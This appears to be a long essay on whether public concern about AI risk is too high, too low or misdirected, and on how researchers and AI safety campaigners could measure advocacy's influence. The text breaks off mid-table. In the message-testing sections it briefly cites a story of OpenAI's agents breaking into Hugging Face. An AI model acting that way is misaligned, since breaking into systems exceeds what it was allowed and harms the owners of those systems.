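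In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on controlling superintelligence. The team broke up less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received close to that share. Also in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise.

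A company is more likely to drop a safety commitment if concern is too low, but companies also drop commitments that turn out to be badly designed, and they should if, for example, a safety test no longer detects anything. Timing helps distinguish the two cases. A company that drops a commitment just as keeping it becomes a competitive disadvantage probably cared less about the commitment than about its competitors. It also helps to look at what replaces the commitment. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, which give outsiders more information than they had before but don't commit the company to stopping development.

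Lawmakers have also moved more slowly than the public says it wants. Most Americans said in a Quinnipiac poll that they wanted independent safety standards for AI companies, but no federal law requires them. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then signed a narrower transparency law a year later.

This gap is a weak sign, because American law often lags behind polls. Large majorities have told pollsters for decades that they want background checks on all gun sales, but no federal law requires them. The comparison also assumes that the public wants the right amount of regulation, which is the question in dispute. If voters were badly overestimating the danger, a legislature that held back would be correcting their mistake. Politicians also risk little by ignoring voters who want strict rules but care far more about the cost of living than about AI when they choose a candidate.

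### When both kinds of sign appear

The signs of too much concern mostly describe protesters, newspapers and voters, while the signs of too little mostly describe companies and legislatures. Both could therefore be right about the same country, because the public could worry too much while companies and legislators worry too little.

Suppose Ruth considers three explanations equally likely: the country worries too much about AI in general, too little, or about the wrong things. She then learns of a costly rule that protects nobody and of a serious accident that a company found late. The percentages are again her guesses, and she treats the two discoveries as independent under each explanation.

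| Explanation | Chance of the useless rule | Chance of the late discovery | Chance of both | Ruth's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much concern | 60% | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Too little concern | 20% | 60% | 12% | 20% |
| Misdirected concern | 60% | 60% | 36% | 60% |

Someone who noticed only the rule would call for less concern, or for more if they noticed only the accident. In the table, the two signs together make misdirection three times as likely as either of the other two possibilities. A commentator who subtracted one sign from the other would lose this information, concluding that concern was about right on average and overlooking the people affected by the rule or the accident.

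If concern is misdirected, redirecting it would help more than raising or lowering its overall level. Kasirzadeh suggests a confidential database of AI accidents and near misses, like the one that pilots and air traffic controllers use. It would directly address the late discoveries, take nothing away from people who use AI, and be worth having whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 10%. It would also let later observers see how long companies took to notice each accident and whether the delays were getting shorter, instead of relying on anecdotes.

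## How the influence of advocacy is measured

If concern about AI is misdirected, the people and organisations trying to change opinion or policy on the risks of advanced AI might be able to redirect it. Supporters credit this advocacy movement with putting human extinction on governments' agendas, and critics accuse it of making AI companies rich. Both claims depend on what would have happened without the movement, which nobody can observe. Researchers call this the attribution problem.

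The problem arises even in simple cases. In 1995 Shell announced plans to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace called for a boycott, many German drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations, and within weeks the company dropped its plan. Giugni (1998) points out in *Was It Worth the Effort?* that a politician could have intervened behind the scenes, so the boycott may not have been the cause.

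Larger changes are harder to explain. A demonstration in Leipzig in January 1989 drew at most 200 people. Weekly marches there that autumn drew between 110,000 and 450,000, and East Germany's communist government fell. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union had weakened that government, and they probably also made people more willing to march. When one development causes both protest and political change, the two will occur together even if the protest has no effect.

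### What counts as success

The sociologist William Gamson made the best-known attempt to measure the success of such groups. He took a random sample of 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945 and assessed each for two outcomes. A group won acceptance if the authorities came to treat it as legitimate, and it won new advantages if the people it represented gained something it had asked for. An AI safety group could achieve either outcome without the other.

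| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Legislators consult the group and pass the law it wants | Legislators often invite the group to testify but pass nothing |
| **No acceptance** | Legislators pass the law but refuse to meet the group | Legislators ignore the group and its demands |

Gamson found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and that centralised, bureaucratic groups did better than those split by factions. Groups that used violence or disruption also succeeded more often, but they may have used these tactics because they were already strong enough to get away with them. The finding therefore doesn't show that the same tactics would have helped a failing group.

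In 1980 Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data and found that organisation and tactics made no difference, and that national crises mattered far more. Giugni (2008), in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, considers this the most serious challenge to Gamson's findings, which several other reanalyses largely confirmed.

*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) argues against judging a group by whether it achieves its own programme. In the 1930s a movement called the Townsend Plan demanded pensions of $200 a month for elderly Americans and quickly signed up almost a million members. It never won those pensions, but the legislators it endorsed increased spending on the elderly. A group can also set back its own cause by provoking a backlash.

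Amenta and colleagues recommend looking separately at four stages of lawmaking: getting an issue onto the agenda, writing the law, passing it and carrying it out. Protest seems to have the most influence at the first stage. Some effects occur outside lawmaking. *The Cultural Impacts of Social Movements* (Amenta and Polletta, 2019) argues that movements' most important effects are often cultural, including shifts in public opinion.

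When researchers add public opinion to their models, the apparent effect of protest on policy often shrinks or disappears. This may be because politicians were following the voters and ignoring the protesters. It may also be because the protesters had persuaded the voters, in which case a model that holds opinion constant leaves out the protesters' main achievement.

### How often movements matter

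Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles, published between 2001 and 2009, that examined the political influence of 54 movements or movement organisations. The articles reported at least some positive influence in all but four cases. The reviewers rated the influence strong in 18 cases and moderate in 20, together about 70% of the cases.

A new movement shouldn't expect to do as well, because more than half of the cases came from five of the most prominent American movements, and the largest movements had the best results. Only three of the 24 studies of labour, Black civil rights and feminism found weak or no influence, while 13 of the 30 studies of other movements found weak, no or negative influence. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* adds that researchers usually take up the subject because they already assume that movements matter.

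The review also finds that movements struggle on some subjects, including military policy and decisions with a lot of money at stake. AI regulation involves both.

### Rain on the Tea Party

One way around the attribution problem is to use a natural experiment, in which chance takes the place of random assignment. On 15 April 2009, the conservative Tea Party movement held more than 500 rallies across the United States, and it rained on some of them. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) compared counties where it rained with counties that were about as likely to get rain but stayed dry.

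Rain roughly halved attendance at Tea Party protests, a reduction equal to 0.082% of a county's population. In the 2010 House elections, the Republican vote in rainy counties was lower by 1.04% of the population, or 12 to 13 votes for each protester who stayed away. Dry counties also had more Tea Party organisers a year later, and representatives from dry districts voted more conservatively in Congress.

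Madestam and colleagues checked that the rainy and dry counties had voted similarly in 2008. They also repeated the analysis with rain on other dates from 1980 to 2008, and no other date produced as large a combined effect.

Their calculation assumes that the rain affected votes only by reducing the number of protesters. The researchers acknowledge that good weather might also have brought more press coverage. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to the weather, each of which could be another way for rain to affect the outcome. *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, objects that rain in different places is correlated. One storm can soak hundreds of counties, so the rain in each county can't be treated as an independent event.

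Most other effects of rain that Wednesday would presumably have faded in the 18 months before the election. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the rallies mattered, but weaker evidence for the figure of 12 votes per protester. Its own national estimate of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes from 440,000 to 810,000 protesters implies only about seven votes each.

### Surveys before and after a blockade

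Researchers who know that a protest is coming can survey people before and after it. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked the M25 motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022. The research organisation Social Change Lab had advance notice and arranged for YouGov to survey people on 4 November. YouGov surveyed 1,415 of them again after the blockade.

Social Change Lab looked for a radical flank effect, in which an extreme group changes support for a moderate one. Support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies rose too, but people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil showed no extra increase.

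The United Nations climate conference COP27 opened the day before the blockade and lasted until 18 November, which makes the blockade's effect harder to isolate. The researchers think the conference explains the greater support for climate policies. They think the blockade caused at least part of the change in attitudes towards Friends of the Earth, because that change was linked to awareness of Just Stop Oil. But people who followed the news closely that fortnight would have seen more of both events. The first survey might also have influenced answers to the second by inviting people to compare a radical group with a moderate one.

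Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive protest, cites the rise as 2.02 million additional supporters for Friends of the Earth in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). That number includes anyone who changed their mind because of COP27.

### Experiments on radical tactics

Random assignment removes this problem. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports experiments in which 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States read invented newspaper articles about a protest movement. Some articles described an entirely non-violent movement, and others described one with a radical wing. The radical wing increased support for the moderates in the British experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the American one.

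Other experiments disagree about whether radical tactics help or hurt the wider cause:

- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that extreme actions reduced support for both the activists and climate policies, and did nothing for a moderate group.
- Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. The activists became less popular, but the researchers found no evidence of damage to the wider movement.
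- Stanford Graduate School of Business reports six experiments on causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. Extreme protests made people identify less with the cause.

Radicals usually lose support, so people who attack data centres probably make themselves unpopular. It is uncertain whether they also make AI regulation less popular.

These experiments also leave out a main reason for disruptive protest, which is to get attention. Everyone in an experiment reads the article, but newspapers may ignore a peaceful march and put a blockade on the front page. A tactic that repels a few readers could still help if it introduces the issue to many more people. The experiments also measured immediate reactions to a short text, and people may react differently after months of coverage.

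### Following a decision step by step

Historians and political scientists often use process tracing, in which they study a single decision for evidence that a movement's demands reached the people who made it. John Skrentny used this kind of evidence to study why the US Labor Department's affirmative action rules included some ethnic groups and excluded others. Amenta and colleagues report that Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited even though the organisations representing them had made little effort to be included. White ethnic groups lobbied for inclusion but failed because of how officials perceived them.

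Someone who looked only at the rules might have credited the first three groups' organisations with a victory they had done little to win. Researchers can catch this mistake through process tracing, but they need honest and complete records. Officials rarely write down that a campaign frightened them, and campaigners tend to remember their own meetings as decisive. A single case also can't show how often similar campaigns succeed.

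### Why advocacy resists ordinary evaluation

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that the methods charities use to evaluate clinics and job training are almost useless for advocacy. An advocacy group may see no progress for years and then win suddenly, or lose after doing everything right, so it can't measure its progress the way a food bank can count the people it feeds each day.

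Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns. Advocates of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Environmental groups spent more than ten years on a similar campaign for cap and trade, a system of tradable permits to limit carbon emissions, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. An evaluator who had studied only the health campaign might have recommended its methods to the environmentalists, who were already using many of them. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck.

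Teles and Schmitt add that successful tactics lose their effect, as flooding Congress with phone calls did once everyone was doing it. Early victories can also mislead funders, because a minor law may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, or may alert the opposition. Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to make many different bets, judge them together over a long period, and evaluate how well an organisation adapts instead of scoring each campaign.

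In a reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, professional evaluators agreed that advocacy was different but said they had more tools than randomised trials. For example, they ask advocates to state in advance how they expect change to happen, and then check which assumptions were wrong. This would also reduce the risk, in Teles and Schmitt's approach, that an evaluator who relies on judgment and personal contacts will mistake a well-connected organisation for an influential one.

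### The 2023 letter and statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused, so the letter failed to achieve its stated goal. It may still have drawn attention to the issue, and the statement on extinction risk published two months later may have done the same.

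Polls can't show how much advocacy has raised public concern about AI. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. In those months, advocates published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a statement on extinction risk, but ChatGPT also spread around the world and OpenAI released GPT-4. Pew asked its question too rarely to separate the effects of these events.

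Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. Neither result shows that the statement persuaded anyone, because the people who agreed may have already held that view before it was published.

The dates of Britain's decisions are more informative. The government announced its £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have caused it. It announced the AI Safety Summit in June, about a week after the statement, which is consistent with the statement having influenced that decision. But the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in late May, and officials may already have been planning the summit. Drafts and interviews could help establish whether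 the statement made a difference.

### Laws that advocates backed

The link between advocates and legislation is easier to see in California. The Center for AI Safety had organised the extinction statement, and its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report recommended more transparency from AI companies, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, drew on it for the narrower law that passed in 2025.

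Advocates clearly influenced the agenda and the content of the first bill. Their influence on the second is harder to judge because it also reflected the experts' report and objections from industry. They won some of what Gamson calls "new advantages", and the Townsend Plan shows why partial victories should count. Whether the law has made AI any safer depends on how companies and regulators carry it out.

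In August 2025 investors and technology executives also launched Leading the Future, a political fundraising group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI regulation. A full measure of the movement's influence would have to subtract the effect of any opposition it provoked, though some opposition would surely have appeared anyway once AI companies had enough money at stake.

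### A bestseller and a Harvard talk

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in September 2025, but sales measure only how many people bought it. National polls are too imprecise to detect the effect of a book. If 500,000 Americans had read it and all of them had become newly worried, the share of worried adults would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points. The book could have had more influence through the journalists and politicians who read it, but establishing this would require process tracing.

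Kestin and Soares measured how a talk about the book affected its audience. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

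The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because participants chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 participants, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

| How much they had already heard about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
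|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no control group. This matters less than it would in a survey lasting weeks, because little else could have changed people's minds in an hour. The main difficulty is telling persuasion from politeness. People who have just heard an author argue that AI will probably kill everyone may feel pressure to give a higher estimate, even anonymously. The researchers acknowledge this. They report that the data are 3,734 times as likely under a tendency for estimates to rise as under equal movement in both directions, but that ratio doesn't show why people changed their answers.

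The pattern in the table is also less certain than it looks. The survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who had just learned a lot might have underestimated what they knew before. The expert group had only ten people, two of whom changed their answers. One of the researchers was also the speaker.

A stronger study could offer tickets by lottery to people who wanted to attend, then survey winners and losers a month later. This would show whether the change lasted, and the delay would reduce the pressure on respondents to give polite answers.

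Even a lasting change in people's estimates is an improvement only if it brings them closer to the true risk. The talk made their estimates less accurate if that risk is about 5%, and more accurate if it is 90%.

### What a change of mind costs

Some advocates have begun to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety communication. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published estimates for video channels. They multiplied each channel's total viewing time by ratings for the quality of its audience and its message, then divided by its costs. The result, in quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar, can show which channels get attention most cheaply. It doesn't show whether viewers changed their minds, and the ratings depend on the raters' views of what makes a good message.

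An estimate that included persuasion would have more steps, each uncertain. Suppose a talk like the one at Harvard costs $50 per person and raises the average estimate by six points. That is about $8 per point. If half the change is politeness and half of the rest fades within a month, the cost rises to about $33 per point. The next steps, from belief to political action and from action to lower risk, are much harder to measure.

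Advocacy could be worthwhile even if nobody can detect its effect. A $1 million campaign for a law that would prevent $1 billion of expected harm would break even by making the law 0.1 percentage points more likely to pass. None of the methods above could reliably detect a change that small. But supporters of a useless campaign could also claim that its effect was too small to detect.

### Whether talk of doom enriched the AI companies

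The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the movement has achieved the opposite of what it wanted. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published two days after Coxon's thread, Marcus (2026) argued that a decade of doom talk had made the leading AI companies wealthier and more powerful. He accepts that people inside the companies really are afraid, so he doesn't accuse them of inventing the danger to sell their products.

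The causal claim is that AI companies would have raised less money if nobody had warned about extinction, presumably because the warnings made AI look more powerful to investors. Marcus supports this with a claim about timing, that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time the alarm sounds.

Technical progress could explain the same pattern. A model such as GPT-4 impresses investors and frightens researchers, so investment and alarm would grow together even if neither affected the other. The pause letter was dated eight days after GPT-4's release. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare alarms and breakthroughs that happened at different times.

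| Event | If alarm attracts investment | If progress attracts investment |
|---|---|---|
| A breakthrough and an alarm together | Investment rises | Investment rises |
| An alarm without a breakthrough | Investment rises | Little change, or a fall |
| A breakthrough without an alarm | Little change | Investment rises |

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 belongs mostly in the bottom row, because the great public alarm came months later. Investors were already excited by then, which favours the progress explanation. Coxon's thread belongs in the middle row, because a resignation isn't a new product. Researchers could compare how the share prices of listed AI companies and other technology companies moved in the hours after he posted. Venture capital deals take months to negotiate, so researchers would also need investors' internal memos to see whether investors cited the danger as a reason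 to invest. In an experiment, researchers could show investors the same business plan with and without a warning about extinction.

Marcus's charge is more convincing for the companies' early years. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get its early funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have written this partly to tease a critic, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI began.

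Some of the money came directly from people worried about extinction. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to effective altruist causes, led its $580 million round the next year.

Together the two funding rounds were less than 3% of the $25.2 billion that generative AI attracted in 2023. Early funding can still matter much more than its size suggests, because a company that never starts can't raise billions later. But without OpenAI and Anthropic, other companies might have built similar systems somewhat later. Google was already investing heavily in AI, and its researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017.

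The evidence therefore supports a narrower charge than Marcus's. Fear of AI helped create some of the leading companies, but there is much less reason to think public warnings brought in the billions that followed.

### Whether the Coxon thread changed opinion

The claim that the thread changed public opinion has the same weakness, because the polls that followed it also reflect other alarming news about AI that summer. The thread's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of the reactions to it. Marcus's article shows that Hubinger's post supporting Coxon had 37.2 million views, and some readers may have found a current employee's admission more persuasive than a former employee's accusation.

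Answers to the few questions that pollsters repeated around that time shifted by three percentage points or less. This makes a large change in general attitudes to AI unlikely, but the polls could easily have missed a smaller one. A three-point rise would mean about eight million American adults had changed their answers. If 20 million adults had read the thread and one in ten had become concerned, the national figure would have risen by less than one point.

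Polls already under way on 8 September might provide a natural experiment. Researchers could compare people interviewed in the days before the thread with people interviewed in the days after. People didn't know the resignation was coming, so it couldn't have influenced their choice of interview date. The groups could still differ, because people who answer a pollster's first call may not resemble those who answer the fifth. Researchers would therefore have to compare the groups' ages, education and politics. They could also compare answers about AI with answers about an unrelated danger, to see whether people had become more worried in general.

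Researchers could also show the thread to a random half of a new sample. Many participants will already have heard about it, so the experiment would probably underestimate the thread's original effect. It would also measure the effect of reading the thread, whereas most people who learned about it probably did so from the news.

The thread's influence on politicians is easier to trace. Researchers could ask Ted Cruz's staff what prompted him to call the risk "scary as hell", and whether his office had discussed extinction before September. If he later proposed a law, they could compare its text with earlier drafts and what advocates had asked for.

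## How a movement could monitor its own influence

Outside researchers usually study a campaign after it has ended, but campaigners can collect evidence while they still have time to change course, and some already do. The scheme below combines existing ways of evaluating advocacy with methods from public health, electoral politics and forecasting. The proposals in the right-hand column would be new to most advocacy groups.

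| Step | Existing practice | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the goal in advance | Groups draw a roadmap from their tactics to a policy goal | A level of public concern at which to stop pushing |
| 2. Survey the public repeatedly | Health campaigns do this | Identical wording, probability samples and waves large enough to detect small changes |
| 3. Check understanding | Health campaigns ask whether people remember an advert | Compare what people think it claimed with what it claimed |
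| 4. Test messages in randomised trials | Political campaigns test persuasion | Measure hopelessness, hostility and support for poor policies as well |
| 5. Track media, bills and citations | Common in advocacy evaluation | Count how often the coverage gets the claim wrong |
| 6. Record forecasts | Some groups publish probabilities | Deadlines and scores |
| 7. Invite criticism | Governments commission outside evaluations | Pay critics, and keep a public list of corrections |

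### A goal and a stopping level

LFA Group's *Advocacy Evaluation Mini-Toolkit* (2013) advises organisations to begin with a roadmap of their tactics, ultimate goal and the interim outcomes that would signal progress. For a law on testing AI models, the interim outcomes might be a mention in a legislative debate and then a committee vote. Such a roadmap doesn't usually include the point at which the public would be worried enough.

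*Theory of Change*, by the international protest group PauseAI, calls for a worldwide halt to work on the most advanced AI until developers can make it safe and the public has democratic control over it. These conditions for ending the halt are hard to turn into a number. In the forum discussion *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing*, one participant objected that what mattered was whether pausing was better than not pausing, not the absolute level of risk.

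A stopping level for public worry may be easier to set, and some campaigners may already be close to theirs. PauseAI thinks most people want AI slowed down and doesn't consider a lack of public support the obstacle. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the group's British branch, says persuading more of the public to be concerned is not the branch's comparative advantage at the moment. These campaigners want organised pressure. But *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes, describes a member of the European Parliament who agrees with PauseAI but asks for more public support before acting. A movement should therefore set separate levels for belief, worry and policy demand, since it could have reached one and still be far from another.

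Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States, closed after achieving its goal. Its *The Roadmap to Victory* treats majority support as a means of encouraging legislators and judges to act. According to HuffPost's *Freedom To Marry Shares Lessons From Victorious Equality Campaign*, its founders designed the group to close once it had won marriage equality nationwide. The Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015, and Dallas Voice reported that the group's last day of business would be 29 February 2016. It left behind a website of lessons for other campaigns. No court can rule that superintelligence is safe, so AI campaigners would have to decide for themselves when to stop.

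Tsui, Hearn and Young (2014) warn in *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy* that sticking strictly to a plan works badly in advocacy, where goals and opportunities can change at short notice. A movement can allow for this by fixing only its stopping levels and leaving its tactics open. If new evidence about AI justifies a different level, the movement should publish the change, with the date and the reason, before it sees the next survey.

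### How many people to survey

To find out whether it is near a stopping level, a movement has to ask the same question repeatedly, in the same words. The number of people it needs in each wave is:

**people per wave = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ change²**

Here *p* is the share of people giving the answer. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the survey's power, its chance of detecting a real change of the stated size, at 80%. For a three-point change near 50%, the formula gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.85 ÷ 0.03², or about 4,360 people.

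| People per wave | Change a pair of waves would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 5.3 points |
| 3,500 | 3.3 points |
| 4,360 | 3 points |
| 9,800 | 2 points |
| 39,200 | 1 point |

None of the five probability surveys that Roser collected had as many as 4,360 respondents. Survey waves of 1,400 people, about the size of Quinnipiac's March survey, would detect a real three-point rise only about a third of the time. A campaign that relied on them could overshoot its target by several points without noticing.

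The formula assumes simple random sampling. Pollsters also weight answers to match the population, which makes the results less precise. If weighting increased the variance by half, each wave would need about 6,540 people. Interviewing the same people in both waves reduces the number needed. If their answers in the two waves had a correlation of 0.6, about 1,740 people would be enough, ignoring weighting. But answering questions about extinction may make people think about it more, so the second wave should include some new people for comparison.

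Few AI safety groups could pay for such a survey on their own. Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total spending since 2023 at under $600,000, across more than 15 countries. Several groups could share one survey, which would also stop each group from choosing the poll it liked best.

### What audiences think they heard

Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper, sees an advert which correctly states that the median AI researcher in a survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. A week later, she misremembers this as most researchers expecting extinction. If the movement asked her only how worried she was, it would count the advert as a success, even though it left her misinformed.

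To test whether viewers remember a message accurately, campaigners could list its claims before releasing it. Afterwards they would show viewers a mixture of those claims and claims it didn't make, and ask which ones were in the message. People who hadn't seen the message would answer the same questions, to show how many viewers could have answered correctly by guessing. If most viewers remember a larger risk than the message stated, the campaign is in effect exaggerating the risk, even if its script is accurate.

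Listing the claims is harder for a speech or an interview. The method that Koçak and colleagues used on podcasts could help, since it extracts a speaker's conclusions and the premises behind them. They found 1,943 conclusions, 76% of which relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated about 95% of their forecasts outright but left more than 40% of their value judgments implicit. A movement can therefore fairly test audiences on forecasts, but a listener who misreports a speaker's values may have had to guess them.

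At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares measured people's confidence but not their understanding. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate of the risk rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among people who had heard only a little about the subject before. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had gained clarity. It could also mean that an hour of argument had made newcomers too sure of themselves. Asking people a few questions about what Soares had claimed would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

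### Testing messages for harm

Political campaigns have tested their adverts for years. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 randomised experiments on 617 adverts, with more than 500,000 respondents. The average advert shifted voting intentions by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the election. Popular theories, such as the idea that negative or emotional adverts work better, explained little of the variation in adverts' effects, and what worked in one election often didn't in the next. Campaigners who trust their instincts about which message works will therefore often be wrong.

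These effects are useful for ranking messages but not for predicting how a country will respond. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* confirms the researchers' estimate that effects are about 100 times as large in surveys as in the field. The rankings also require large samples. By the formula above, reliably detecting a one-point effect near 50% would take about 39,200 people in each group, although asking people for their views before they see the advert can reduce that number.

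Groups concerned about AI have started testing messages too, mostly with weaker methods. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and both groups found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

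This was a change of course in response to evidence. The story probably helped, but the test can't show how much, because the researchers also changed other parts of the script, including an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction, and didn't assign people to the two versions at random.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages. Each person saw four at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about extinction ranked last. The method ranks messages against one another, so a message in last place might still persuade people. It also relies on people to judge what would move them to sign a petition or contact a politician.

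*Effective AI Outreach* reports a simpler pilot in which 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of reading. However, people are poor judges of how much their views have changed, and these participants could easily guess which answer the researcher wanted. A randomised comparison group would have helped with the first problem, but only partly with the second.

None of these tests reported whether the messages did harm. Three kinds of harm deserve routine questions:

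- **Hopelessness.** *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a young person who read experts' warnings about extinction and then panicked about the future, feared for their family and lost their sense of meaning. One case can't show how common this is, but a trial could.
- **Hostility.** A trial could ask whether it is acceptable to threaten AI researchers or damage data centres.
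- **Support for poor policies.** *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay in favour of using the public's dislike of AI, acknowledges the worry that a backlash could produce ineffective rules that do more harm than good. A trial could ask about one useful rule and one useless rule to see whether a message increases support for both.

Health campaigns show why these questions matter. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) compared the "truth" anti-smoking campaign with one sponsored by tobacco companies. Young people who remembered "truth" adverts were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the companies' adverts, whose slogan was "Think. Don't Smoke", became more likely to intend to smoke soon. The adverts may not have caused either difference, because remembering an advert is not random.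 Even so, a survey that asked only about awareness would have missed both differences.

### Records, forecasts and critics

Evaluators already count news coverage and follow bills through legislatures, practices that Innovation Network's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* calls media tracking and policy tracking. A movement could also count how often officials and researchers cite its work. Tsui and colleagues recommend that a group keep a basic log of what it did, when and with whom, what it was trying to achieve and what happened. Global Family Research Project's *What's different about evaluating advocacy and policy change* adds a debrief after an intense period of campaigning, while people still remember it.

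A log would have improved the PauseAI UK review. The review reported that the group had shown a documentary in Parliament, which "helped to inform MPs and Peers" about possible AI laws. When a commenter asked how many had come, the answer was two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff. The group also named three MPs it believed had used its notes in a debate, one of whom had since proposed an amendment the group had suggested. This is better evidence of influence than attendance, because anyone can compare the notes with the speeches.

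In the same exchange, the organiser made several forecasts, including a 20% chance that PauseAI UK would have 10,000 dedicated volunteers before transformative AI arrived, rising to around 50% if it had ten staff. At the time, about 20 people gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes. Publishing these forecasts was unusually open, but nobody can score them until people agree that transformative AI has arrived. A better forecast would be "At least 200 people will give five hours a month by December 2027", because it sets a deadline and defines who counts as a dedicated volunteer.

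Critics are more useful if the movement pays them and publishes what they find. They should include people who think the risk is overstated, because supporters are less likely to question a claim they agree with. The errata to the study of political adverts are a good model for corrections, since a campaign that corrects small errors in public will find it harder to hide a large one. The errata list six mistakes, including a figure of 1.5 points that should have been 1.4 and a co-author missing from a citation. They also include the original text and a statement that none of the mistakes changes a conclusion.

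### One invented year

Suppose a coalition of AI safety groups wants a law requiring independent tests of powerful AI models. In January it publishes its stopping levels and surveys 4,400 randomly chosen adults. In December it asks another 4,400 randomly chosen adults the same questions.

| Answer | January | December | Rule published in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the testing law | 61% | 65% | Stop seeking more public support at 70% |
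| Put extinction this century above 20% | 24% | 28% | Stop all frightening messages at 30% |
| Think nothing anyone does about AI will matter | 18% | 22% | Investigate a rise of 3 points |
| Want AI banned from hospitals | 20% | 21% | Investigate a rise of 3 points |

The coalition chose 20% in the second row because that was the highest median among the expert groups described earlier. If the experts' estimates rise, the cut-off will rise too. The 30% limit is a judgment, and critics can challenge it before the results come in.

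Each change has a margin of error of about two points, so the first three increases are probably real and the last may be due to chance. The surveys can't show whether the coalition caused any of the increases, so it runs a trial in which 12,000 people see one of two adverts or an unrelated video. "Countdown" shows a clock running down to human extinction. "Break-in" tells the Hugging Face story and explains how tests could prevent similar accidents.

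| Result | Countdown | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the testing law | +3 points | +4 points |
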